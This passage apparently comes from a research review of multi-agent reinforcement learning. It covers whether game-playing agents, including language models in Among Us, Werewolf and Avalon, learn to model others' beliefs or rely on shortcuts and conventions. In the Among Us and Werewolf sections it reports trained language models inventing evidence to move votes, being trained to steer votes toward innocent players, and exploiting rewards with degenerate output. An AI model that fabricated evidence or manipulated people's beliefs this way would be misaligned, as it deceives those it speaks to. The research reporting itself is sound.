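As $\lambda$ rises, DEPT changes the baseline, comparing the most common outcome with the highest value the fast average has reached and rarer outcomes with the lowest. If those extremes were 0.4 and −0.3, a draw at full intervention would have an advantage of −0.4 and a rare win an advantage of 1.3. The policy then moves away from whatever led to the draws.

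Wang and colleagues measured win rates against three commercial language models. These are the averages for the smaller of their two models, with draws counted as failures to win:

| Game | Before training | Best other training method | DEPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't Say It | 3.4% | 45.9% | 56.7% |
| Negotiation | 1.0% | 20.7% | 32.4% |
| Two Dollar | 1.6% | 27.9% | 34.1% |

The gains shrank on harder versions of the games that the models had not trained on, where DEPT led the next-best method by less than 1 percentage point in two cases and by 2.5 in the third. One version changed the value of each resource from match to match and allowed fewer turns, so players had to work out quickly what the opponent wanted. DEPT won 15.4% of those matches, against 14.5% for the next-best method. Keeping outcomes varied clearly improved play, but apparently did little to help players infer a particular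 opponent's preferences. DEPT would also intervene needlessly in a game such as noughts and crosses, where perfect players always draw.

### The pull of simple features

Neural networks tend to pick up simple features that predict the right answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) cite image classifiers that recognise objects by their backgrounds. They expect theory of mind to be even more vulnerable to such shortcuts, because training puts no specific pressure on agents to infer what others think.

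Simple features also have an advantage because they can be learned earlier. To act on the rival's belief in the two-box game, a network has to register what the rival saw, remember it and use it to choose a box. None of these steps increases the reward until the others work. If each worked independently in one round out of ten, all three would work together in one round out of a thousand. The screen rule has fewer parts, so the network will probably learn it first. Once the network follows that rule, a choice based on the rival's belief earns exactly the same reward, so $A-B$ is zero and nothing pushes the network to switch.

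Zhong and colleagues found an especially simple shortcut in popular training questions about beliefs. The right answer was almost always where the object had been when one particular character left the scene, namely the character whose belief the question asked about first (Ayla, in "Where does Ayla think Murat will look?"). Language models trained on questions with such shortcuts failed to give logically sound reasoning 90% of the time, and they generalised markedly worse.

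### Partners who adapt to the shortcut

The explanation so far assumes that the other player's strategy is fixed. When both players learn, each can make the simpler strategy more attractive to the other.

Suppose two players can pool their information. Each either cooperates, which means sharing what it knows and heeding what the other shares, or plays alone. Both earn 4 if both cooperate, a player who cooperates without the other earns 0, and playing alone always earns 3. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though any one of them could catch a hare. If the partner cooperates with probability $p'$, cooperating earns $4p'$ on average, and the update towards it is

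$$p(1-p)(4p'-3).$$

For two learners who both start at one half, this is 0.25 × (2 − 3) = −0.25. Each becomes less cooperative, which lowers the value of cooperating for the other, and they drift towards playing alone and earning 3. A learner whose partner cooperated a fixed 90% of the time would become more cooperative, since 4 × 0.9 − 3 is positive.

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, calculated how often learners escape this trap if their starting probabilities are random. Let $\varepsilon$ be what a player loses by deserting a cooperating partner, divided by what it loses by cooperating with a partner who plays alone. The chance of ending in cooperation is at most

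$$\frac{2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}{1+2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}.$$

With the payoffs above, $\varepsilon$ is 1/3 and the limit is 7/16, which is the chance that at least one learner starts above 3/4. If the learners adjust their probabilities directly and in small steps, the true figure is only 1/8, because their starting probabilities have to add up to more than 1.5.

Tang and colleagues also ran PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, on versions of the game where an agent that cooperated alone earned between −5 and −100. PPO rarely learned to cooperate, and did so less often as the penalty grew. In more complex games with the same structure, standard methods failed even with advanced exploration techniques. Agents did find the cooperative strategies when trained on many copies of the game with randomly altered payoffs, and they could then use those strategies in the original game.

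Such traps can occur even when learners don't avoid any situations. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) constructs a cooperative game in which two agents keep returning to every situation whatever they do. Policy gradient can still lead them to the worse of two joint policies.

A similar problem in cooperative learning is called relative overgeneralisation. A learner judges each action by its results with a partner who is still exploring, so it comes to prefer actions that do fairly well with any partner over the action that does best with a good one. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three actions. Both players earn 3 if both choose A, both lose 6 if only one does, and both get 0 otherwise. With a partner who chooses at random, A averages −3 and each of the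 other actions averages −2. A is the better choice only if the partner chooses it more than two fifths of the time, but a random partner chooses it only a third of the time.

One remedy is to make learners optimistic, so they give more weight to an action's good results than to its bad ones. In the stag hunt, an extreme optimist would compare only the best payoff of each action, 4 against 3, and cooperate. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a milder form on a small grid where the best meeting point carries a penalty of 10 if the partner strays. Optimistic learners were more likely to reach that point than ordinary learners, which often settled at a safer, inferior one. Optimism suits cooperative games in which the bad results come from a partner's early mistakes, but against a real opponent it could make a learner underestimate the danger.

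Communication may fail to start for much the same reason. Early in training, messages are mostly noise, so listeners learn to ignore them, and speakers then gain nothing by making them informative. Petran and Edelkamp saw this happen between two parts of a single agent. When they trained the network that predicted opponents together with the rest of the agent, the predictor's early maps were no better than noise, and the part that chose actions learned to ignore them and rarely recovered. Training the predictor first on recorded games solved the problem.

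### Does competition force belief modelling?

Competition might overcome some of these obstacles, because a habit that works against current opponents stops working once later opponents learn to exploit it. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes the best-known demonstration, an OpenAI experiment in which teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers scored the opposite. Neither team received a reward for using the objects.

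At first the agents ran and chased. After about 25 million games, hiders began to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later hiders had learned to move the ramps away and lock them in place. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, seekers discovered that they could use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter. Hiders responded by locking every box. Baker and colleagues suggest that competition under simple rules could lead to open-ended growth in complexity, though they doubt that this environment has more than six stages.

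The hide-and-seek experiment shows that competition can repeatedly break up established habits, but it did not test whether agents model beliefs. A hider can learn to lock ramps because games with loose ramps went badly, without representing what any seeker thinks. The follow-up tests covered counting, memory and building, and agents that had played hide-and-seek did better than both comparison groups on three of the five. The escalation also depended on the environment. Fewer stages appeared when the researchers varied it less, and box riding exploited the agents' ability to push themselves along without touching the ground.

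Aru and colleagues doubt that standard deep learning leads to theory of mind. No task unmistakably requires theory of mind, they argue, so designers can only reward success at tasks that people solve with it. Agents may succeed in other ways, and Aru and colleagues list possible shortcuts for several well-known tasks, including their own group's perspective-taking experiment, though they do not claim that the agents used them. Harder games would not solve this, in their view, because complex games also contain statistical regularities that an agent can exploit. They instead recommend open-ended environments with many tasks and many other agents, because children do not acquire theory of mind by practising false-belief tests.

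They suspect that even this will not be enough. Infants have built-in biases that direct their attention to faces, speech and gaze, and understanding false beliefs may depend on language. In *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, Aru and Vicente (2018) had already argued that scaling up the methods of the time would most likely not produce human-level theory of mind, and proposed giving agents a special sensitivity to other agents.

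The argument about shortcuts is hard to dispute, since the two-box game shows that reward alone may not distinguish a behaviour rule from belief modelling. The argument about innate biases is more speculative. Even if human infants need them, other learning systems may not, and evolution presumably produced them without selecting for theory of mind itself.

Newer evidence suggests that agents can learn to represent some things about others without built-in biases. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained ordinary neural networks with memory to cook soup with partners of varying skill. The agents received no reward for modelling their partners, but could decide which task each partner worked on. Their memories came to contain information about how fast the partner was at each task, and they worked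 well with partners they had never met. When the researchers removed the agents' control over the partner's task, this information became much weaker, even weaker than in agents trained with only one partner. Reward can therefore lead an agent to model others when the model affects its best action. But a partner's false belief, unlike its speed at a task, is neither stable nor directly visible in its behaviour.

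*Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) reports that behaviour resembling theory of mind emerged in language models as they played poker against one another. Agents that showed this behaviour followed a standard strategy 67% of the time, compared with 79% for the others, and departed from it to exploit particular opponents. Adapting to opponents is consistent with modelling their beliefs, but tracking their habits can be enough, as it was for the poker agents that learned from fixed tables of probabilities. Language models have also learned from human writing about what people think, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what competition could teach an agent that starts from nothing.

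Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, separated winning from belief tracking more directly. They reduced hide-and-seek to two hiding places and matches of 50 rounds. In each round, the seeker gains 1 point for choosing the hider's place and loses 1 otherwise, and the hider scores the opposite. A language model trained by reinforcement learning scored as follows per match.

| Opponent | Score as seeker | Score as hider |
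|---|---|---|
| Repeats a winning choice, switches after a loss | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Models how the other player learns | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

Choosing at random averages zero against any opponent, so the model did well only against the opponent with a simple habit. Xie and colleagues had no scores for the same model before this training, so we can't tell how much reinforcement learning contributed. They also gave another version of the trained model either accurate information about its opponent's beliefs or the same information shuffled. Some of its choices changed, but its predictions were not clearly better with the accurate information.

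## What shortcuts do agents learn in hidden-role games?

In a hidden-role game, a small team that knows everyone's allegiance plays against a larger team whose members know only their own. The best-known example is Mafia, also called Werewolf. In a common seven-player version, two werewolves face a Seer, a Doctor and three ordinary villagers. Each night the werewolves pick a victim, the Seer checks whether one player is a werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player. Each day the survivors discuss who the werewolves might be and can vote one player out. The village side wins by removing both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

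Hidden-role games seem to require belief modelling because players so often act to change what others believe. In Werewolf, a werewolf who pretends to be the Seer needs a story that fits what the villagers already think, and the villagers should consider whether a werewolf would tell the same story. False beliefs are also common, since the werewolves survive only while enough villagers are wrong about them.

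The rules reward only votes and survival, so any cue that identifies werewolves helps a villager. Even genuine deduction about roles doesn't require modelling other players' beliefs. "Player 4 is probably a werewolf" is a belief about the hidden state of the game, whereas "Player 2 thinks that Player 4 is the Seer" is a belief about another player's belief.

### Winning at Among Us without finding the imposter

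*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates and one imposter move around a small grid of rooms, and each player sees only what happens in its own room. Crewmates have tasks to complete and see nothing while working on one, so they can miss a murder right beside them. When someone reports a body, every survivor speaks twice, in at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and then they all vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish all the tasks. The imposter wins when only one crewmate is left.

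The players were copies of RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without further training, it won fewer than 20% of its games as a crewmate. Sarkar and colleagues first trained it with plain reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This reward is sparse, meaning that it arrives only once per game. Crewmates also earned some reward for completing tasks, but none for a good argument or a correct vote.

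This training raised the win rate well above that of the original model, and above that of a version with 7 billion parameters. But the crewmates did not learn to identify the imposter. In one test, Sarkar and colleagues started with a model they had already trained to identify imposters. Reinforcement learning quickly destroyed this ability, and the crewmates ended up voting for each player with equal probability.

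Random voting does the crewmates more harm than good. Suppose that after one murder the three remaining crewmates and the imposter each vote for another player at random. The imposter is voted out only if at least two crewmates vote for it. All three do so with probability 1/27 and exactly two with probability 6/27, but in a third of the two-vote cases the imposter's own vote produces a tie. The imposter is therefore voted out in 5/27 of cases, or 19%, and a crewmate in 15/27, or 56%, so most of the crewmates' extra wins probably came from finishing tasks.

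The reward did little to encourage crewmates to vote better, because a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose, or vote wrongly and win because the others voted correctly. As with the small-food habit in the two-box game, a better policy existed under the same rules, but the agents did not learn it.

### Silent crewmates

When Sarkar and colleagues trained all four crewmates at once, the crewmates learned a different kind of shortcut. Sometimes they learned to produce a blank line on each turn, so that only the imposter spoke, and they voted out whoever did. They also learned to wait together in the starting room, where they would either witness the murder or vote out the player who left. These strategies won almost every game in the first round of self-play, before the imposter had a chance to adapt.

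Each shortcut is an arbitrary convention that works only because all the players trained together follow it. Unlike the random voters, the silent crewmates identify the imposter almost perfectly, but they need no evidence about the murder and no idea of what anyone believes. Speech is a visible cue that picks out the imposter, much as the screen picks out a mistaken rival in the two-box game.

An imposter that knows the convention can defeat it by staying silent too. The discussion then gives the crewmates no information, so they have only what they saw before it. If they are all waiting in the starting room, the imposter can wait with them. The crewmates then have no murder to witness, and nobody is completing tasks.

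A crewmate from outside the group causes just as much trouble, because if it speaks, the team can't tell it from the imposter. A team that chooses at random between two speakers ejects the innocent one half the time. If one crewmate has already been murdered, ejecting another leaves only two, and the next murder ends the game.

Sarkar and colleagues used this weakness to remove the conventions. They froze one of the four crewmates, preventing it from learning during self-play. The frozen crewmate still spoke and moved, so the other three could no longer treat speech or movement as proof of guilt. This remedy changed the conditions of the game rather than the learning algorithm.

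### Rewards for listening and speaking

The frozen partner made the conventions unprofitable, but it did not teach the crewmates to find the imposter by honest means. For that, Sarkar and colleagues added two training signals. Before the discussion and after every message, the game asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for. Let $q$ be a vote for the true imposter, and let $\pi(q\mid\tau_t^i)$ be the probability that crewmate $i$ gives to this vote after everything it has observed up to time $t$. The listening loss is

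$$L_{\text{L}}=-\log\pi(q\mid\tau_t^i).$$

A crewmate's listening loss falls from 1.39 to 0.11 as the probability it gives the true imposter rises from 0.25 to 0.9. Training reduces this loss at every survey, whichever team eventually wins. Training on this loss alone raised the model's accuracy at naming the imposter from 20% to 62%.

The speaking reward depends on how a message changes these probabilities. If $C_t$ is the set of living crewmates and $t'$ is the time of the previous survey, the speaker receives

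$$r_t^{\text{s}}=B_t-B_{t'},\qquad B_t=\sum_{k\in C_t}\pi^k(q\mid\tau_t^k).$$

Suppose three crewmates each give the true imposter a probability of 0.3, so their sum, $B_{t'}$, is 0.9. If a message changes their probabilities to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the sum becomes 1.4 and the speaker earns 0.5. The full method adds the listening loss to the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and subtracts the speaking reward, with a weight on each. Imposters train with the speaking reward reversed, so they gain when crewmates give the true imposter a lower total probability.

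Crewmates trained with both the listening and speaking signals won twice as often as those trained by plain reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from the listening signal. Once crewmates could identify the imposter, they often shared their suspicions without being rewarded for it, and the speaking reward added relatively little.

Sarkar and colleagues then trained new imposters against the crewmates, new crewmates against those imposters, and so on. After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate against imposters trained to beat them settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the training run. This is a far better result than the silent crewmates' near-perfect score, even though the silent crewmates had a higher win rate in the first round.

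The speaking reward also led crewmates to invent evidence. Their messages often resembled reports of things they had seen, such as a player leaving the room where the body lay, but sometimes these reports were made up. This is unsurprising, because under the reward formula a false statement that moves votes towards the imposter earns as much as a true one. Sarkar and colleagues are unsure whether larger models would do the same, since a small model may just fail to recall what it saw.

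These crewmates may not have needed to model what their listeners believed. Naming a player made the others more likely to vote against that player, so a crewmate could earn much of the speaking reward just by naming its suspect. Crewmates that had not seen the murder tended to support whatever others claimed, and imposters exploited this by copying how crewmates talked and accusing someone else.

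### Do better Werewolf players infer roles better?

In Among Us, agents trained with plain reinforcement learning played better but became much worse at inferring other players' roles. Four studies of Werewolf allow a comparison, although they trained different parts of the agent and only two tracked role inference as well as game results.

In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a fixed language model guess everyone's role and propose several actions. Reinforcement learning trained only a small network that chose among the proposals. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), a team with some of the same members, trained the language model itself. They sorted possible remarks into a limited number of types, used a game-solving algorithm to find which types worked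 best, trained the model to prefer such remarks, and repeated the process.

*Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first trained a model to imitate expert players, then had it play against a variety of other models and trained it on its own moves, labelled as desirable or unacceptable. The paper likens this to reinforcement learning from recorded games. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) came closest to plain self-play. A single model played every role, and each player received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost, with a discount for players who left the game early.

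| Study | Win rate before and after | Role inference before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Yu and colleagues | Villagers: 23% to 30% | Not compared; the model that guesses roles stayed fixed |
| Xu, Gu and colleagues | Villagers: 18% to 27% | Accuracy: 60% to 73% |
| Ye and colleagues | Both sides: 54.6% to 61.0% | F1 score for finding werewolves: 0.734 to 0.734 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Werewolves: about 55% to 72% | Not measured |

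The 2023 agent shows that play can improve even when the explicit guesses about roles don't change. One sound habit it learned was for the Doctor to protect itself on the first night, which is best because any other player might be a werewolf. The trained agent did this 94% of the time, whereas the language model alone protected someone else 38% of the time. Role inference still mattered, since villagers won 22% of games when the agent lacked only the proposals and 16% when it also lacked the guesses. An entry to a Mafia competition described in *MINDGAMES* (2026) has a similar design, with a frozen language model and a separate trained network that also predicts roles.

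In the 2025 study by Xu, Gu and colleagues, win rates and role inference improved together on both sides. Better inference could explain the better play, but villagers may have predicted roles better without reasoning better, because their teammates gave them clearer evidence. The same agent played the whole village side, and its Seer learned to ask openly for votes against a suspected werewolf. The win rates also have margins of error of about 10 percentage points.

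Ye and colleagues found that their models won more games without getting better at inferring players' identities. They tested the models on 51 games between human experts, with 5,130 predictions about players' identities. The F1 score, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of werewolves found, did not change. Accuracy at telling which side a player was on fell from 79.3% to 78.4%. But the share of correct votes rose from 71.1% to 73.8%, and abstentions fell from 5.8% to 1.5%. The model had apparently learned to make better use of what it could already infer. Inference also had little room to improve, since the human players' own F1 score was 0.742.

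The same study provides direct evidence against learning from results alone. A smaller version of Ye and colleagues' model won 45.8% of its games on average when they labelled every move in a won game as desirable and every move in a lost game as unacceptable, compared with 54.5% when they judged each move separately.

Jiang and colleagues report that 51% of surviving villagers recognised deception, against 34% of those who had left the game. This compares players within games, not the model before and after training, so it does not show that training improved the skill. Survivors also have more rounds in which to show that they recognise deception. The werewolves' 72% is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the simplified Mafia game of *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), for example, random voting gives the mafia a two-thirds chance of winning.

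Self-play produced a cruder shortcut in this study. One side always wins at Werewolf, so some players earn the full reward however badly everyone plays. The models repeated the game's instructions or mixed several languages, and winning reinforced these habits. Training collapsed without measures to prevent this. Jiang and colleagues started from records of expert play and had another language model, GPT-5, check every message. A message that failed the check earned no reward of its own, even if the speaker's side won.

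### Rewarding role inference directly

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. They first rewarded only wins, training one player at a time in six games while fixed language models filled the other seats. Learning was erratic. In Werewolf, the trained player's success rate peaked at about 88% but ended at 38%. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter version, the rate ended close to where it started.

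Rewarding models for identifying hidden roles from a record of part of a game worked much better. In Werewolf, the score of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rose from about 0.46 to 0.65. The improvement was greatest when the model had the most evidence. Its F1 score for finding the werewolves rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day of a game, but from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. A fixed assumption about who tends to be a werewolf would not produce this pattern, so the model had probably learned to combine evidence from several rounds.

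Zhang and colleagues trained a single policy to play the entire good side in full games. They rewarded it for correct beliefs about roles, for swaying other players' votes, and for events such as the removal of a werewolf, but not for winning. In six-player Werewolf, the win rate rose from about 25% to almost 100%, and role inference improved with it. In the nine-player game, the win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. Role inference improved early in training but then became less steady, while wins and influence over votes kept rising, so better inference can explain the early gains more easily than the later ones.

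Having one policy play a whole team also led to the silent crewmates in Among Us. Zhang and colleagues tested the nine-player policy against werewolves played by nine models, and it won between 72% and 96% of games. It may have learned skills that transfer to new opponents, as they conclude, but a convention shared by the villagers could also produce these wins. The policy's F1 score for finding werewolves, between 0.52 and 0.64, suggests that it did infer something about roles. Still, a convention can work against new opponents too. In Among Us, the rule "vote out whoever speaks" works against any imposter that speaks, including one the crewmates have never met. Detecting a convention would require testing the policy against a werewolf trained specifically against it, or alongside a villager from another training run, and Zhang and colleagues did neither.

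In One Night Werewolf, Zhang and colleagues used a reward for influence to train a Minion, a player who helps the werewolf, to draw votes towards an innocent player of its choice. One model's success rate rose by 28.7 percentage points. They acknowledge that such a gain could come from evidence, clear argument, repetition, a confident tone or a quirk of the particular models listening. Only some of these would require the Minion to consider what its listeners believed, so the gain doesn't show whether it did.

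### Knowing a role and knowing what others believe about it

All these measures of role inference compare an agent's guesses with the true roles, so they do not test whether it knows what other players believe. Suppose a crewmate in Among Us sees Red commit a murder. Green, who was working on a task in the same room, saw nothing and suspects Blue. The witness could correctly name Red as the imposter but fail to predict that Green would vote for Blue. A crewmate could therefore have a listening loss of almost zero and still be wrong about how other players would vote.

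The speaking reward comes closer to requiring a model of other agents' beliefs, because it depends on what other crewmates believe. If Green suspects Blue, the witness might do best to explain why Blue is innocent. But bluntly accusing Red may also make Green think Red is more likely to be guilty, and the witness can do that without knowing whom Green suspects.

The Assassin's role in Avalon, another game that Zhang and colleagues used, seems to require more. Good and evil players vote on teams for a series of missions, and one good player, Merlin, secretly knows who is evil. Even if the good side succeeds in its missions, the evil side wins if its Assassin correctly names Merlin. The Assassin therefore has to work out which player is acting on knowledge of who is evil.

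When Zhang and colleagues trained agents on wins alone but kept each one in a single role, only the Assassin improved steadily. It also said less and less, giving short replies of agreement during the missions and in effect saving its effort for the final guess. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the close link between the Assassin's reward and a single inference.

Even the Assassin can guess who Merlin is from behaviour alone. It knows its evil teammates, so it could name the player who most often votes against teams that include them. Merlin's knowledge is always correct, so the task has no false-belief trials that could distinguish this rule from a model of Merlin's beliefs.

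## What do cooperative agents learn instead of tracking what a partner knows?

The silent crewmates in Among Us won by following a convention that any outsider would have broken. Self-play often produces such conventions in fully cooperative games, where players share a reward and so nobody gains by deceiving a teammate. Two agents that train together can settle on an arbitrary code and then respond correctly to each other's signals without having to represent what the other knows.

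### Hanabi and the meaning of a hint

Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards but their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to play each colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point for each card played in order, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. Discarding a card or playing a 5 restores a token. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card out of order, and it scores nothing if it loses all three.

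Good play seems to depend on knowing what a partner knows. Hint tokens are scarce, so a player shouldn't waste one on something the partner has already worked out, and a hint often has to convey more than its literal content. The player therefore has to foresee what the partner will conclude from it. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a player who learns that one of her cards is green. The colour is grounded information, which is true whatever her partner had in mind. If the two have agreed to point out a colour only when the card is playable, the hint also means "play this card" by convention. A missing hint can be informative too, because it implies that the situation calling for it has not come up, as *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) points out.

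Conventions that arise in self-play can be strange. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), one agent named a particular colour as a signal for its partner to discard its first card. An agent from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Each reading had worked in that agent's own training. When the two agents play together, the one giving the hint is in effect wrong about what its partner will believe. An agent with a fixed code repeats this mistake, but one that modelled beliefs could notice it and change its hints.

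### Cross-play

Cross-play is a test that pairs agents from separate training runs which have never met. For a two-player game, let $J(\pi_A^1,\pi_B^2)$ be the average score when an agent from run A plays first and an agent from run B plays second. The cross-play score averages over both orders:

$$\text{XP}(A,B)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_A^1,\pi_B^2)+J(\pi_B^1,\pi_A^2)\right].$$

Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with SAD, a strong self-play method, varying the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play, where both players come from the same training run, and 2.52 points with agents from other runs. Almost all of their skill depended on codes they shared only with their training partners.

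### Other-Play

Other-Play, a method Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes codes that depend on interchangeable labels. They illustrate the idea with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers. If both pick the same lever, the reward is 1 for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and score 1 with their own partners, but strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine and average 0.11. Only the tenth lever has a different reward from the rest, so two strangers do best by both choosing it.

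To apply this to a larger game, the designer first lists its symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling the game that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi these are the 120 ways of swapping the five colours. At the start of every training game, each agent receives its own random relabelling, so one agent's blue may be the other's red. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right],$$

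where $\phi$ is a randomly drawn relabelling. A code such as "blue means discard your first card" now works only one time in five, so the agents gain little by learning it. Other-Play thus assumes that the partner follows the same policy but may have attached different labels to it.

Other-Play raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely changed its self-play score. Another version of SAD also learned to predict which of its own cards were playable, which encourages it to rely on grounded information. This version scored 17.65 in cross-play without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

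Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams kept their points even if they lost all three lives. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play, where its partners differed from it only in their random starting point, but this did not make it a good partner for people.

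Other-Play has two main limits. The designer has to know the game's symmetries, and the method does not prevent conventions that treat all labels alike. One agent trained with it used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which still works if the colours are swapped. In Hanabi, the method consistently led to codes based on rank, because ranks are not interchangeable when cards must be played in order.

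Cross-play usually pairs agents trained with identical code, whereas independent developers would each write their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters for Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative card game. They created 22 implementations by varying details such as the network type and learning schedule, then kept the 11 that played well enough. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one. Pairing agents trained with identical code was therefore an adequate test here, though the study covered only one game and one method.

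### Off-Belief Learning

Off-Belief Learning changes how an agent interprets what its partner has already done. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a starting policy $\pi_0$, usually one that moves at random.
2. Train a network to guess the agent's own hidden cards from the record of the game, on the assumption that all past moves came from $\pi_0$.
3. Whenever the agent makes a move in training, draw a possible hand from this network, try the move in an imagined game with that hand, and let the partner reply with the new policy $\pi_1$.
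4. Adjust $\pi_1$ towards moves that score well in the imagined games.

The agent assumes that its partner played by $\pi_0$ in the past and will play by $\pi_1$ in the future. A random player has no reason to name one colour over another, so a hint reveals only which cards have that colour. But the agent expects its partner to use that information sensibly, so hints are still worth giving.

Hu and colleagues demonstrate this with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, for 0.5 points. Self-play agents learn to use the light as a code for the pet. They earn 10 points with partners who share the code and lose 10 with partners who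 learned the opposite code.

Under Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats the light as random. Guessing would then earn 0 on average, so he declines to guess and both earn 0.5. Removing the barrier to show him the pet earns 10 − 5 = 5, which is the best Alice can do, and every training run reaches this solution. If Alice also expected Bob's future moves to be random, as she would at the first level of an older method called cognitive hierarchies, removing the barrier would be pointless and she would end the game.

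The procedure can be repeated, with $\pi_1$ taking the place of $\pi_0$. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level-1 agent, which shares useful facts and makes sensible plays. If its partner avoids a move that looked good, the level-2 agent infers that the partner probably knew something against it. These are the results for two-player Hanabi, including scores with three unfamiliar bots:

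| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With a bot that signals by rank | With a bot that signals by colour | With a bot that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
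| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The level-1 agents scored almost 21 points without any conventions, and more than 60% of the cards they played had a known colour and rank. Three further levels added only about three points in self-play. Other-Play's high score with the rank bot is misleading because that bot came from one of the Other-Play training runs.

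Off-Belief Learning comes closer to belief modelling than Other-Play does, but the network in step 2 predicts the agent's own cards, which are part of the game's hidden state, rather than the partner's beliefs. The imagined replies in step 3 do depend on what the partner could have seen, so the partner's point of view shapes the training. The finished policy may still consist of habits that suit partners like the imagined one. It also keeps the same assumption about how its partner plays, even when the partner's moves contradict it.

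Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often adapt to each other within a game and that their method can't reproduce this. The method also requires players to take turns. If both move at once, as in the lever game, separate training runs can settle on different solutions unless the designer puts the moves in order. Like most such methods, it assumes that both partners know exactly what game they are playing. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that this assumption rarely holds in complex real-world settings, so they train agents on inaccurate descriptions of the game.

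### Compatible with each other but not with people

A much simpler change to training turned out to work even better in Hanabi. Many learning algorithms include an entropy bonus, a small incentive to keep choosing among several actions instead of settling on one. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, used the policy-gradient method PPO with a larger bonus than usual. After training, they made each agent always take its most probable action. (A Dec-POMDP is the standard mathematical model of a cooperative game in which each player sees only part of the situation.)

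| Players | Cross-play with a small bonus | Cross-play with a large bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.45 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 21.27 |

The two-player score slightly exceeds the 24.30 that the same group obtained with six levels of Off-Belief Learning, and training took far less computing time. Forkel and colleagues also proved that, for policies stored as a table, training with a large enough bonus reaches the same policy from every starting point if it follows the exact gradient, but that policy may be poor. In a version of the cat-and-dog game where showing Bob the pet takes 8 points off the score, doing so still earns 2 points if he always guesses right. With a large bonus he makes too many mistakes during training, so Alice learns to end the game for 1 point. In Yokai, agents became fully compatible only when the bonus was so large that they could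 hardly learn to play.

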